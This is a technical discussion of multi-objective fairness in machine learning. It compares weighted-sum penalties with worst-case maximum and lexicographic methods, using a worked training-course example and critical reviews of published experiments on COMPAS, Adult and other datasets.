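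These exchange rates are constant. Reducing a gap from 0.30 to 0.29 lowers the sum by as much as reducing it from 0.01 to 0, and reductions in other gaps can offset a gap of any size. With equal weights, gaps of 0.30, 0 and 0 give a lower sum than three gaps of 0.11.

The weights set the rate at which the developer would accept an increase in one penalty for a reduction in another, while the available models determine the rate at which that trade is possible. If the front is smooth, the sum is lowest where these two rates match, except on some fronts where they match only at points that don't minimize the sum.

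### Which models a weighted sum can find

If every weight is positive, any model that minimises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because a model that dominated it would have a smaller sum. The same proof works for a single penalty.

The proof fails if a weight is zero, because the dominating model might be better only on the gap with zero weight. The textbook appendix *Multi-objective Optimization* allows zero weights but wrongly calls every minimiser Pareto optimal. When some weights are zero, we can guarantee only that no model beats the minimiser on every objective.

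The proof does not assume convexity, so a global minimiser of a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal even on a non-convex problem. *A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* (2021) reports that weighted sums failed on all but one of its test problems, which were mostly non-convex, and warns that fairness papers using them may be presenting models that are not Pareto optimal. This can happen only if training stops before reaching the global minimum or a weight is zero. However, the guarantee covers only the quantities in the objective. If those are surrogates measured on training data, a different model may have smaller counted gaps for new people.

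Non-convexity also prevents the weighted sum from selecting some Pareto-optimal models. When two objectives are plotted on the axes of a graph, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the total means sliding this line towards the origin until it is about to leave the region of available models. If the front bulges away from the origin between two models, the line leaves the bulge before it leaves at least one of the two, whatever its slope, so no choice of weights selects a model on the bulge.

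The same argument works for any number of objectives. Suppose model c is at least as bad on every objective as the average of models a and b, and worse on one with a positive weight. Its total then exceeds the average of their totals, so at least one of a and b has a lower total than c. But c can still be Pareto optimal, because there may be no model that achieves the average of a and b.

*Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) explains that a weighted sum can recover the whole front if the region is convex once we add every outcome that is worse than an available one. Dents on the far side of the region, among the bad models, therefore don't stop the sum from recovering the front. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that the sum finds only the two extreme solutions if the front is concave throughout.

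Choosing from a finite list of trained models creates small dents in the Pareto front even when the underlying region is convex. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) scattered points uniformly over a square and proved that, as the number of points grows, weighted sums miss at least a sixth of the Pareto-optimal ones on average. In its experiments, weighted sums missed about 30%. *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2015) extends the bound to d objectives, where the missed share is at least (d − 1)/(4d − 2), or 21% for error and three gaps. But the theorem assumes that some candidates come arbitrarily close to zero on every objective, which is impossible when fairness criteria conflict, so this figure is only a rough guide.

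Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, found the same weakness in models that learn several tasks at once. They trained a linear network with a single hidden unit to predict the torques of three robot joints, and tried 100,000 random weightings of the three errors. Nearly all the solutions were good at one or two tasks and poor at the rest. Two optimisers designed for several objectives found balanced solutions that none of the weightings had produced.

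In that experiment, the tasks conflicted because the network was too small. Hu and colleagues show that with at least as many hidden units as tasks, one network can achieve the best result on all of them, and any choice of weights will lead to it. A larger network does not remove the conflict between fairness criteria, because it does not change the base rates.

### The jump from M1 to M2

The training-course example has a front of the difficult kind. Again, t is the probability that the developer judges a member of group B by M1, the lenient rule, instead of M2, the strict one. As t rises, the selection and error-rate gaps fall linearly. The predictive-value gap, 96t/(150 + 170t), rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so it is concave. Adding straight lines to a concave curve leaves it concave, and a concave curve over an interval is lowest at one of its ends. Every weighted sum that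 gives the predictive-value gap a positive weight is therefore lowest at M1 or M2, although every mixture between them is Pareto optimal.

The table leaves out the error term and gives the selection and error-rate gaps a weight of 1 each:

| Weight on predictive value | Total for M1 | Total at t = 0.5 | Total for M2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.467 | 0.55 | M1 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.569 | 0.55 | M1 |
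| 1.23 | 0.549 | 0.616 | 0.55 | M1 |
| 1.24 | 0.552 | 0.618 | 0.55 | M2 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.774 | 0.55 | M2 |

With equal weights, the even mixture is worse than either pure rule. The choice switches at a weight of 0.37/0.30, or about 1.23. Below this, half of the people from B who get a place will drop out. Above it, the developer turns away 40% of the people in B who would have finished. A developer who wanted something in between could try weights for ever without finding it, whereas the worst-case maximum picks a mixture, at about t = 0.65. (Including the error term moves the switch to about 1.08, because M1 makes more mistakes.)

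With equal weights, the slope of the total is +0.27 at M2 and −0.23 at M1, so moving away from either rule raises the total. Gradient descent that starts with t below about 0.28 will end at M2, even though M1 has the lower total. The starting point determines which rule training reaches for any weight on predictive value between 0.58 and 2.63.

### Why randomising does not fill the gap

Hu and colleagues suggest randomisation as a remedy. If a system uses one network with probability t and another with probability 1 − t, its expected loss is the average of their losses, weighted by those probabilities. Mixing can therefore remove every non-convex part of the Pareto front, so that each point on it is optimal for some set of weights.

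The remedy requires each loss to be an average over a fixed set of people, as squared error is. True positive rates, false positive rates and selection rates are also such averages, so mixing rules person by person can help with them. Suppose group A has a true positive rate of 0.80 and the developer has two rules for group B, with rates of 0.70 and 0.90. Each rule leaves a gap of 0.10, but an even mixture of the two has a rate of 0.80 and leaves no gap.

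Predictive value is an average over the people the model selects, and mixing two rules changes who is selected. An even mixture of M1 and M2 therefore has a predictive-value gap of 0.204, whereas the average of the two rules' gaps is 0.15.

The developer could instead toss one coin for each year's intake and apply a single rule to all of group B. The expected gap at t = 0.5 would then be exactly 0.15, but the gap in any given year would be either 0.30 or 0. The front would also become a straight line. At a weight of 37/30, the weighted sum would be the same for all values of t, and at any other weight its optimum would still be M1 or M2.

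### Double counting

M1 wins at equal weights partly because two of the three penalties measure related quantities. A group's selection rate depends on its true and false positive rates, so changing the error rates usually changes the selection rate too. Moving from M2 to M1 lowers the selection gap by 0.17 and the error-rate gap by 0.20. If the developer drops the selection penalty, M2 wins with a total of 0.20 to M1's 0.30.

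The choice of model also depends on how the developer divides a criterion into penalties. The example measures equalized odds by the larger of its two gaps. Adding the true-positive and false-positive gaps as separate penalties instead raises M2's total by 0.1625 and leaves M1's unchanged. The weight on predictive value at which the choice switches then rises from 1.23 to 1.78, even though the developer considers predictive parity no less important than before. Halving the weights of the two error-rate penalties lowers it to 1.17.

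Penalties should therefore share a weight if they express the same concern. It is harder to tell which gaps will move together on real data. One can find out by penalising each gap alone and measuring the others, as *FADE* (Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) did on simulated data. Penalising the gap in false positive rates also lowered the gaps in false negative rates and selection rates. The reverse need not hold, as penalising the selection gap cut that gap from 0.26 to 0.04 but slightly raised both error-rate gaps.

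### FADE: 1,331 weightings in a few seconds

FADE builds a model by combining finished predictors, such as a random forest and a logistic regression, each multiplied by a coefficient. The method chooses the coefficients β to minimise

$$E\big[(b^{T}\beta-Y)^2\big]+\sum_j\lambda_j\,(m_j^{T}\beta)^2$$

Here b lists the finished predictors' outputs for a person, Y is the outcome, and m_j lists the predictors' signed gaps on criterion j. The combined model's gap is m_jᵀβ, so predictors that favour opposite groups can offset each other. Setting the gradient to zero gives the answer directly:

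$$\beta=\Big(E[bb^{T}]+\sum_j\lambda_j\,m_jm_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}E[Yb]$$

A computer has to invert a matrix only once, for the model without penalties, and can then try each new set of weights with a little arithmetic. Mishler and Kennedy gave each of three penalties eleven possible weights from 0 to 2,000, which makes 11³ = 1,331 models. On a 2013 laptop, training the base predictors and producing and testing all 1,331 models took less than ten seconds in the simulation and 25 seconds on the Adult census data.

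FADE also avoids the problem of dents because its squared error and squared gaps are all convex in β. Mishler and Kennedy prove that for any set of tolerances on the gaps, some set of weights gives the most accurate model that meets those tolerances. Squaring the gaps matters even where the front has a dent. In the training-course example, the equally weighted sum of the squared gaps is lowest at a mixture, with t at about 0.73.

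To pick one model from the 1,331, Mishler and Kennedy took the one closest to zero, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the error and the chosen gaps. The weighted sum only generates the candidates, and a second, unweighted rule makes the final choice. Some of the results are below, where the gaps are differences in average scores:

| | Squared error | Selection gap | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
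|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no penalty | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Simulation, closest to zero on error and all gaps | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Simulation, same score for everybody | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult, no penalty | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Adult, closest to zero on error and both error-rate gaps | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Adult, same score for everybody | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

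The table supports a weaker claim than Mishler and Kennedy's conclusion that one can sometimes minimise several kinds of unfairness together with little effect on accuracy. In the simulation, the squared error nearly doubled. On the Adult data it rose by 0.02, which is about half of the model's 0.04 advantage over giving everybody the average score. When they also included the selection gap, the error reached 0.17.

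They also describe a yes-or-no version of one Adult model that satisfies equalized odds and demographic parity exactly, with a classification error of 0.24. Labelling everybody in this data negative also satisfies both criteria and gives an error of about 0.24, so the model was probably making the same prediction for everybody.

Their best result came from adding three predictors that other fairness methods had trained. On the Adult data, the selection gap then fell from 0.20 to 0.03, the false-positive gap from 0.14 to 0.01 and the false-negative gap from 0.25 to 0.01, with almost no rise in squared error. The penalised models could still rank people well, with an AUC of about 0.79 compared with 0.81 for the unpenalised model.

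On the COMPAS data, FADE combined COMPAS's own scores with models based only on age and prior arrests. Nearly all of the 1,331 results had a lower error and smaller gaps than COMPAS alone, which had a squared error of 0.24 and a selection gap of 0.15. Even with no fairness penalty, the combined model had an error of 0.22 and a selection gap of 0.09.

FADE's formula requires gaps that are linear in the model's output, so it cannot include predictive parity. The small conflicts between penalties in these experiments therefore do not indicate how strongly error rates conflict with predictive value, which is the conflict that causes the jump from M1 to M2.

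### Stakeholder weights on eight metrics

Rahman and colleagues use the weighted sum to represent disagreement between people. They build eight fairness metrics from three choices:

- comparing group averages, or comparing matched pairs of individuals from different groups
- taking differences in merit between groups as legitimate ("infra-marginal"), or treating them as products of systemic inequality ("intersectional")
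- averaging predictions over everyone, or only over people with a positive outcome

Each metric R is the disadvantaged group's average prediction divided by the other group's, or an average of such ratios over matched pairs. To match people, Rahman and colleagues estimate merit from a single feature, such as prior offences in COMPAS. Training then minimises

$$\text{loss}-\lambda\sum_{m=1}^{8}w_mR_m$$

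The minus sign is there because higher ratios are meant to be fairer. But as printed, the objective also rewards ratios above 1, where the gap runs in the other direction. A developer would need to cap each ratio at 1 or penalise its distance from 1. The matched-pair metrics have another weakness, because ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 average to 1 even though neither pair is equal.

In two case studies, Rahman and colleagues assigned a metric to each of several imagined stakeholders, based on their reading of the literature. On COMPAS, "public safety advocates" wanted parity between matched individuals who reoffended, and "civil rights organisations" wanted parity in average predictions between groups. On MEPS, an American survey of medical spending, healthcare providers and public health officials had the same two preferences about predicting who would need frequent care. The compromise models gave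 these results:

| Weights (individual, group) | COMPAS ratios (individual, group) | COMPAS accuracy | MEPS ratios (individual, group) | MEPS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.76, 0.89 | 92.6% | 0.87, 0.92 | 84.7% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70, 0.92 | 95.7% | 0.81, 0.93 | 85.1% |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.68, 0.94 | 96.3% | 0.72, 0.95 | 85.4% |

The results shift gradually with the weights, so a weighted sum can produce real compromises when the metrics allow them, though none of the eight metrics measures predictive value. Equal weights did not lead to equal losses. When Rahman and colleagues optimised each MEPS metric alone, the individual metric reached 0.91 and the group metric 0.96. With equal weights, the providers gave up 0.10 and the officials 0.03.

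The COMPAS figures need more caution. The model without fairness terms was 96.6% accurate, whereas ordinary models reach about 68% on this data, so the inputs may have revealed the outcome. Training may also have failed to reach the objective's minimum. Optimising the individual metric alone at λ = 1 gave a ratio of 0.83 and an accuracy of 94.3%. The first row of the table puts 2.7 times as much weight on that metric (λ was 3), yet it has a worse ratio and lower accuracy.

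On COMPAS, Rahman and colleagues also found that raising the weight on the group metric towards 1 eventually worsened both that metric and the individual one. They leave the reason to future work, but overlap between the two metrics could explain it. The two weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. If the same changes to the model improve both metrics, and the individual metric responds more strongly, then moving weight to the group metric weakens the total incentive for those changes, so both metrics get worse and accuracy improves.

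### The cost of tuning weights

Trying eleven weights for each of eight penalties would take 11⁸ runs, or about 214 million. Requiring the weights to add up to 1, in steps of 0.1, still leaves 19,448 combinations for each value of λ. A full grid for three penalties is practical with FADE because of its formula, but a neural network has to be retrained for each combination. Rahman and colleagues often switch on only two metrics at a time to plot the trade-off between them, which also keeps the number of runs small. In an experiment on employee performance, *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* adds penalties for several sensitive attributes but gives them all the same λ, which leaves only one number to tune but treats every attribute as equally important.

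Many of the runs will be wasted because evenly spaced weights rarely produce evenly spaced models. The chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* adds that there is no way to know in advance which weights would produce an even spread. Wei and Niethammer space their weights evenly on a logarithmic scale to reduce clumping. In lecture notes for an MIT course, de Weck and Willcox warn that a finer grid will not recover the non-convex parts of the front. In the training-course example, a finer grid would only locate the switch at 1.23 more precisely.

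A well-tuned weight may stop being a good choice once the model is in use. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study a lender who minimises (1 − λ)·loss + λ·unfairness on past data. The loans then change the applicants, since repaying one raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. In simulations based on American credit scores, policies with small fairness weights were dominated after deployment, meaning that a larger weight would have left the lender or the applicants better off and neither worse off. Much depends on how one measures the lender's loss. If it counts all wrong decisions, including creditworthy people turned away, it can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy.

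### The case for adding

Despite these problems, weighted sums often work well. In a bias-mitigation experiment on the Adult data, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared a weighted sum with a method that can reach any part of a front, convex or not. The two fronts looked similar, though the weighted sum needed more settings to cover its front. Any such problem can have a dent in its front, but here the dent was either absent or too small to matter.

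In multi-task learning, studies by Xin, Kurin and their co-authors also found that well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat specialised optimisers. Hu and colleagues, who are critics of the weighted sum, cite and accept these findings but say they still lack a theoretical explanation. Their own counterexample uses a linear network with one hidden unit, so it shows that a weighted sum can fail badly, but not that it usually does.

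The sum also needs only one line of code and an ordinary optimiser, and it is smooth if the surrogates are smooth. If the error and the penalties are convex in the model's parameters, the sum is convex too, so a solver can reliably find its minimum. In that case, varying the weights also covers the whole front.

Finally, a developer who cares about the total amount of unfairness should minimise the weighted sum, because no other way of combining the gaps can produce a lower weighted total at the same level of error. In the training-course example with equal weights, M1's gaps add up to 0.48, while those of the mixture at t = 0.65 add up to 0.55.

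## The worst-case maximum

Instead of adding the gaps, a developer can penalise only the largest one:

$$J(f)=\text{error}(f)+\lambda\,\max_i \Delta_i(f)$$

Under this rule, a model with gaps of 0.30, 0 and 0 has a penalty of 0.30λ, and a model with three gaps of 0.11 has a penalty of 0.11λ. The weighted sum ranks these two models in the opposite order.

One can write the same problem with a single bound s on all the gaps:

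$$\text{minimise}\quad \text{error}(f)+\lambda s\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta_i(f)\le s\ \text{ for every } i$$

For any given model, the best s is its largest gap, so the two forms have the same solutions. The second form suits solvers that handle constraints. A maximum has a kink wherever two gaps tie, whereas each constraint is as smooth as its own gap. (An absolute difference needs two constraints, one for each sign.)

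### Training on one gap at a time

Unless two gaps are tied, a small change to the model leaves the same gap on top. If that is gap m, the gradient is

$$\nabla J=\nabla\,\text{error}+\lambda\,\nabla\Delta_m$$

The worst-case maximum penalizes only the largest fairness gap. Training lowers that gap, and the others can rise or fall without changing the penalty until one of them ties with it. From then on, the penalty falls only if all the tied gaps fall.

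In the training-course example, suppose that training starts at the strict rule, M2 (t = 0), where the selection gap is the largest. Only that gap affects the penalty, so t rises towards the lenient rule, M1. The predictive-value gap rises too, but this costs nothing until the two gaps meet:

$$0.35-0.17t=\frac{96t}{150+170t}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 28.9t^2+62t-52.5=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t\approx 0.65$$

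If training starts at M1, the predictive-value gap is the largest, and t falls to the same point. But under the weighted sum, the starting point could determine which rule training reached.

| | M2 | t = 0.65 (maximum) | M1 (equal-weight sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection gap | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Error-rate gap | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Predictive-value gap | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Largest gap | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
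| Total of the gaps | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Overall error | 0.155 | 0.184 | 0.20 |

Under the mixture, 56% of the people in B who get a place finish the course, and 27% of those in B who would have finished are turned away. The figures are 50% and 20% under M1, and 80% and 40% under M2. Minimizing the maximum produces this compromise, which no weighted sum could produce, but the mixture's total unfairness is higher than M1's.

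The table ignores the error term, which matters only when λ is small or very large. Per unit of t, going from M2 to the mixture raises the error by 0.045 and lowers the largest gap by 0.17, so the mixture is better once λ exceeds about 0.26. Increasing λ further doesn't raise the best t above 0.65, because the error and the largest gap both rise beyond that point. When λ exceeds about 0.69, rejecting everybody gives the lowest objective, if the developer counts the undefined predictive-value gap as zero.

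The maximum also avoids double counting. The error-rate gap is smaller than the selection gap at every t, so it doesn't affect the choice. The developer could delete it, or split it into separate penalties for true and false positive rates, and still get t = 0.65. The same split moved the weighted sum's switching point from 1.23 to 1.78. But the choice still depends on which criteria are included. If the developer deletes the selection gap, the choice moves to t = 0.29, where the other two gaps are both 0.14.

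### How far apart the two choices can be

Write M(f) for a model's largest gap and T(f) for the total of its k gaps. The largest gap is one of the terms in the total, and no term exceeds it, so

$$M(f)\le T(f)\le k\,M(f)$$

Let a be the model with the lowest total and b the model with the lowest maximum. Then

$$M(a)\le T(a)\le T(b)\le k\,M(b)$$

$$T(b)\le k\,M(b)\le k\,M(a)\le k\,T(a)$$

The middle step of the top line holds because no model has a lower total than a. The full line shows that a's largest gap is at most k times the smallest possible. The bottom line uses the fact that no model has a lower maximum than b, and shows that b's total is at most k times the smallest possible.

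With three gaps, the factor is 3. The example is far from this limit, with ratios of 0.30/0.24 = 1.25 for the largest gap and 0.55/0.48 = 1.15 for the total, but other sets of options come close to it. Minimizing the sum selects gaps of 0.29, 0 and 0 over gaps of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, even though the largest gap is then 2.9 times as big. Minimizing the maximum selects the three gaps of 0.10 over gaps of 0.11, 0 and 0, even though the total is then 2.7 times as big.

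The same reasoning works with the error term included, since error + λM ≤ error + λT ≤ k(error + λM). Each rule's choice therefore scores at most k times the minimum on the other rule's objective. This guarantee is weak for a developer with eight criteria, because it allows a score up to eight times the minimum.

### Weights that set ratios

A developer who considers some criteria more important can weight the terms. The general form is the Chebyshev scalarisation:

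$$\max_i\; w_i\,(J_i(f)-z_i)$$

Each objective J_i can be either the error or a gap. Each z_i is the lowest value any available model reaches on that objective alone, and together these values form the ideal point. The name comes from the Chebyshev distance, the largest difference between two points on any coordinate.

Take z as zero for now. In a weighted sum, the weights are exchange rates between gaps. In a weighted maximum they set the ratio of the gaps, because training tends to stop at a tie, where w₁Δ₁ = w₂Δ₂. The table keeps a weight of 1 on the selection and error-rate gaps in the example and again leaves out the error term:

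| Weight on predictive value | Sum's choice | Maximum's choice | Selection gap under the maximum | Predictive-value gap under the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | M1 | M1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | M1 | t = 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 1 | M1 | t = 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1.23 | M1 | t = 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 1.24 | M2 | t = 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 2 | M2 | t = 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

At a weight of 2, the selection gap is twice the predictive-value gap. Between weights of 1.23 and 1.24, the rule that minimizes the weighted sum switches from one pure rule to the other, while the rule that minimizes the maximum barely changes.

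Minimizing the weighted maximum can produce any Pareto-optimal model. Suppose a Pareto-optimal model has values y_i, all above z_i, and each weight is 1/(y_i − z_i), so that every weighted term equals 1. A model with a smaller maximum would have every term below 1. It would then be better on every objective, which is impossible if the original model is Pareto optimal. The proof does not assume convexity, so the result also holds for non-convex fronts, which is why Wei and Niethammer adopt the Chebyshev form.

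Weights in a maximum can also guarantee a limit on a fairness gap before training. *Querywise Fair Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization* (Mahapatra, Dong and Momma, 2023) studies search results, where a ranking should put relevant items first but also give two groups of items similar exposure. The method minimises the larger of the ranking loss, which lies between 0 and 1, and λ times the exposure gap. If some model has an exposure gap of at most 1/λ, both of its terms are at most 1. The best model's maximum is then also at most 1, so its exposure gap is at most 1/λ. With λ set to 5, the gap will therefore not exceed 0.20, provided such a model exists and training finds the minimum. The weight in a sum gives no comparable guarantee, because the resulting gap depends on the shape of the front.

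The choice of ideal point z can change the solution. In the training-course example, the lowest attainable gaps are 0.18 for selection and 0 for the other two. Subtracting them leaves 0.17(1 − t) for selection, always less than the error-rate gap of 0.20(1 − t). The tie is now between the error-rate and predictive-value gaps, at t = 0.29 instead of 0.65. Subtraction makes sense if the developer wants to share out the avoidable part of each gap. But it raises the largest actual gap from 0.24 to 0.30, so a developer who has promised to limit actual gaps should leave z at zero.

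### When the largest gap cannot fall

Suppose the course also takes people from a third group, C, under a rule the developer cannot change, and C's predictive value is 0.40 below A's. The largest gap is now 0.40 at every t, so the penalty is the same for M1, M2 and every mixture. M2 then minimizes the objective because it has the lowest error, and the other gaps no longer affect the choice.

Subtracting the ideal point solves this problem by reducing the stuck gap to zero. It does not help when a gap can fall only if another rises. For instance, suppose there is no group C, but the developer could close a gap of 0.20 between age groups without making anything else worse. At t = 0.65 the largest gap is 0.24 whether or not the developer closes the age gap, so closing it does not improve the objective.

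In general, minimising a maximum guarantees only weak Pareto optimality: no available model is better on every objective at once, but one may be better on some and equal on the rest. The weighted sum with positive weights does not have this flaw, and the standard repair borrows from it. The lexicographic method, which Steuer and Choo proposed in 1983, works in two steps:

1. Find all the models with the lowest weighted maximum.
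2. Among those, choose the one with the lowest sum.

The result is always Pareto optimal. If another model dominated it, that model would have a maximum no higher, so it would pass step 1, and a lower sum, so step 2 would have chosen it instead. In the example with the age groups, step 2 closes the gap of 0.20.

However, with group C in the data and no ideal point, every t passes step 1. Step 2 is then an ordinary equal-weight sum, which picks M1 and brings back the jump between extremes. A developer who prefers compromise could instead use step 2 to minimise the second-largest gap, then the third-largest, and so on, which again gives t = 0.65.

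### Fair actions and fair outcomes

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the lexicographic method to policies that choose an action for each person, such as admission to a programme. It measures unfairness in two ways. The action gap compares how a policy would treat people who differ only in their group, and the outcome gap compares how well those people would fare as a result. Equal treatment need not produce equal outcomes. For example, a job programme can admit men and women at the same rate, but transport or caring duties can stop more of one group from finishing.

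Both gaps can be zero only if, among people with the same characteristics, the group that does better with the action does no better without it. In that case, giving both groups the action with the right probability evens out their outcomes. Otherwise the two gaps conflict, and Bian and colleagues search for Pareto-optimal compromises.

They give a small example with three policies. The weighted scores below put half the weight on each gap:

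| Policy | Action gap | Outcome gap | Weighted sum | Weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| π₂ | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| π₃ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

No policy dominates another. The sum picks π₁ when the weight on the action gap is above one sixth and π₃ when it is below, and never picks π₂. The maximum picks π₂ for any weight between 0.40 and 0.64. The three points illustrate this difference well, but the point for π₃ looks like a mistake. The data-generating process that Bian and colleagues describe gives π₃ an outcome gap of 0.90. With that gap, both other policies dominate π₃, and a weighted sum could pick π₂ if the weight on the action gap were below about 0.09.

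Exact ties are rare in real data, so step 1 would leave step 2 little choice. Bian and colleagues therefore keep every policy whose maximum is within a small slack of the lowest and then, among those, every policy whose sum is within the same slack of the lowest. They repeat this for ten weights and choose the surviving policy with the highest value (the expected reward to the decision maker). Their comparison method replaces the two steps with a weighted sum and uses the same slack.

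Bian and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. One covers 18,276 Belgian motor-insurance customers, whom the policy labels as high or low risk. The dataset does not include premiums, so they generated them from a formula that charges one gender more. The other covers 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme for North American students, and the outcome is whether the person then worked for a start-up. Without a cap on admissions, the best policy was to admit everybody, so they set a cap of 179.

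| | Value | Action gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, no fairness terms | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Insurance, weighted sum | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Insurance, lexicographic maximum | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Programme, no fairness terms | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Programme, weighted sum | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Programme, lexicographic maximum | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The gaps are averages of squared differences. The maximum produced a more balanced policy for the insurer and smaller gaps of both kinds for the programme, at almost the same value. In simulations with 100 training sets of 200 people each, the weighted sum had a lower value and larger gaps than the maximum.

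This is some of the better evidence for the maximum, but it has several weaknesses. Bian and colleagues repeated the programme analysis with a causal definition of fairness, which asks how the policy would have treated the same person had they belonged to the other group. Under that definition, the two methods had nearly equal results, with action gaps of 0.09 and 0.10 and outcome gaps of 0.07 each. A policy that penalised only the action gap made both gaps smaller, at 0.00 and 0.02, though its value was only 0.15. The lexicographic choice was therefore not Pareto optimal in the two gaps, although the theory requires it to be.

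The slack probably explains this. For 335 people, the formula that Bian and colleagues used for the insurance data gives a slack of about 0.26, far larger than the gaps of 0.09 and 0.06. With so much slack, many unfair policies pass, and the final step then picks the most valuable policy that passed. The lexicographic policy also lost 0.78 in value, about as much as the weighted-sum policy, although Bian and colleagues write that their method does not compromise overall revenue.

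### Evidence from neural networks and search rankings

Wei and Niethammer include the error in the maximum too, and minimise the larger of (1 − λ) times the rescaled error and λ times the rescaled unfairness. They trained neural networks on the Adult and COMPAS data with 15 values of λ and 100 random splits, giving 1,500 networks for each task. Their unfairness measure estimates the causal effect of race or gender on the network's internal values, giving most weight to people whose other characteristics make them about equally likely to belong to either group.

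They did not train a plain weighted sum of the same two objectives. Their comparison is with adversarial training, in which a second network tries to guess each person's group from the classifier's score. The classifier minimises its own loss minus λ times the second network's loss, which is a weighted sum, but of different quantities. Of 1,500 networks per method, the numbers that no other network from the same method dominated were:

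| | Adult, gender | Adult, race | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, unfairness measured in one layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, unfairness measured in all layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
| Adversarial training | 13 | 9 | 27 |

The Chebyshev networks also covered more of the range between accurate and fair models, but this is weak evidence for choosing maxima over sums. The comparison used the same kind of causal measure that the Chebyshev networks, but not the adversarial classifiers, had trained on. The adversarial classifiers also had far less training. After a short warm-up, they updated on one mini-batch in each of 200 rounds, whereas the Chebyshev networks made 500 passes through the whole training set.

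Mahapatra and colleagues compared the two rules directly, though with only one fairness term. They trained ensembles of decision trees to minimise either the sum or the maximum of the ranking loss and the weighted exposure gap. For each limit on the exposure gap, they picked the model with the best rankings among those that met the limit on 95% or 99% of searches. The three datasets contained loan applicants arranged into lists of 20, web searches from Bing and product searches from an online shop.

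On the loan and shopping data, the maximum gave clearly better rankings under strict fairness limits, and the sum gave better ones under loose limits. None of the fronts was convex. On the Bing data, the maximum failed because the ranking loss was always the larger term, so the exposure gap never produced a gradient. The results resembled those of training for relevance alone, which made no progress on this dataset. Rescaling the terms can prevent this, but a developer has to notice the problem first. Under a sum, a term that is too small still has some effect.

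Mahapatra and colleagues also tried taking the maximum separately for each search and averaging the results. A search with very unequal exposure then produces a fairness gradient even if exposure is roughly equal on average. The per-search maximum gave better rankings than the single maximum under moderate limits but worse ones under strict limits.

### Penalising the larger of sufficiency and separation

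Gultchin and colleagues come closest to the problem of conflicting criteria. Their penalty is

$$\max(\Delta^{\text{suff}},\,\Delta^{\text{sep}})$$

With two groups, the worst-case maximum is the largest of the gaps in true positive rate, false positive rate, positive predictive value and negative predictive value (the share of people labelled negative who are in fact negative). They argue that it works as a safeguard. Training for accuracy alone tends to keep the sufficiency gaps, those in the two predictive values, small, but penalising only error rates can push them up. Under the maximum, a sufficiency gap can rise without adding to the penalty only until it becomes the largest of the four.

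They tested the penalty on COMPAS, the Adult data, American school records and a set of coloured digits, using the multi-objective algorithm of Padh and colleagues. Their main baseline penalises only the gap in true positive rates. Averages over 40 runs for the first three datasets include:

| Dataset and gap | True-positive penalty only | Maximum of all four gaps |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, true positive rate | 0.098 | 0.09 |
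| COMPAS, false positive rate | 0.054 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS, positive predictive value | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| School records, false positive rate | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| School records, positive predictive value | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| School records, negative predictive value | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| Adult, positive predictive value | 0.12 | 0.099 |
| Adult, negative predictive value | 0.114 | 0.118 |

The penalty should shrink the largest gap, but among the gaps in the table, it clearly does so only on the school records. On the Adult data the largest gap falls from 0.12 to 0.118, and on COMPAS it rises slightly. On the coloured digits, the maximum's gaps are about 0.01 smaller than the baseline's in two rates and about 0.01 larger in the other two. The results on the school records are also unstable, with three of the 40 runs ending in high error and a very large predictive-value gap.

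A second comparison takes the maximum over only the error-rate gaps. On COMPAS, this lowered the gap in true positive rates to 0.06 but raised the gap in positive predictive values to 0.134. On the digits, it made almost no difference. On the Adult data, this version was more accurate and had smaller error-rate gaps, and Gultchin and colleagues concede that it may be the better choice there.

Since the main baseline is a single criterion, these experiments mostly test whether it helps to penalise several criteria, and say little about whether a maximum is better than a sum. Gultchin and colleagues did try the sum and the mean of all the violations, but those results appear only in an appendix, as a graph without figures. (The sum and the mean differ only by a constant factor, so they are really the same penalty with two values of λ.)

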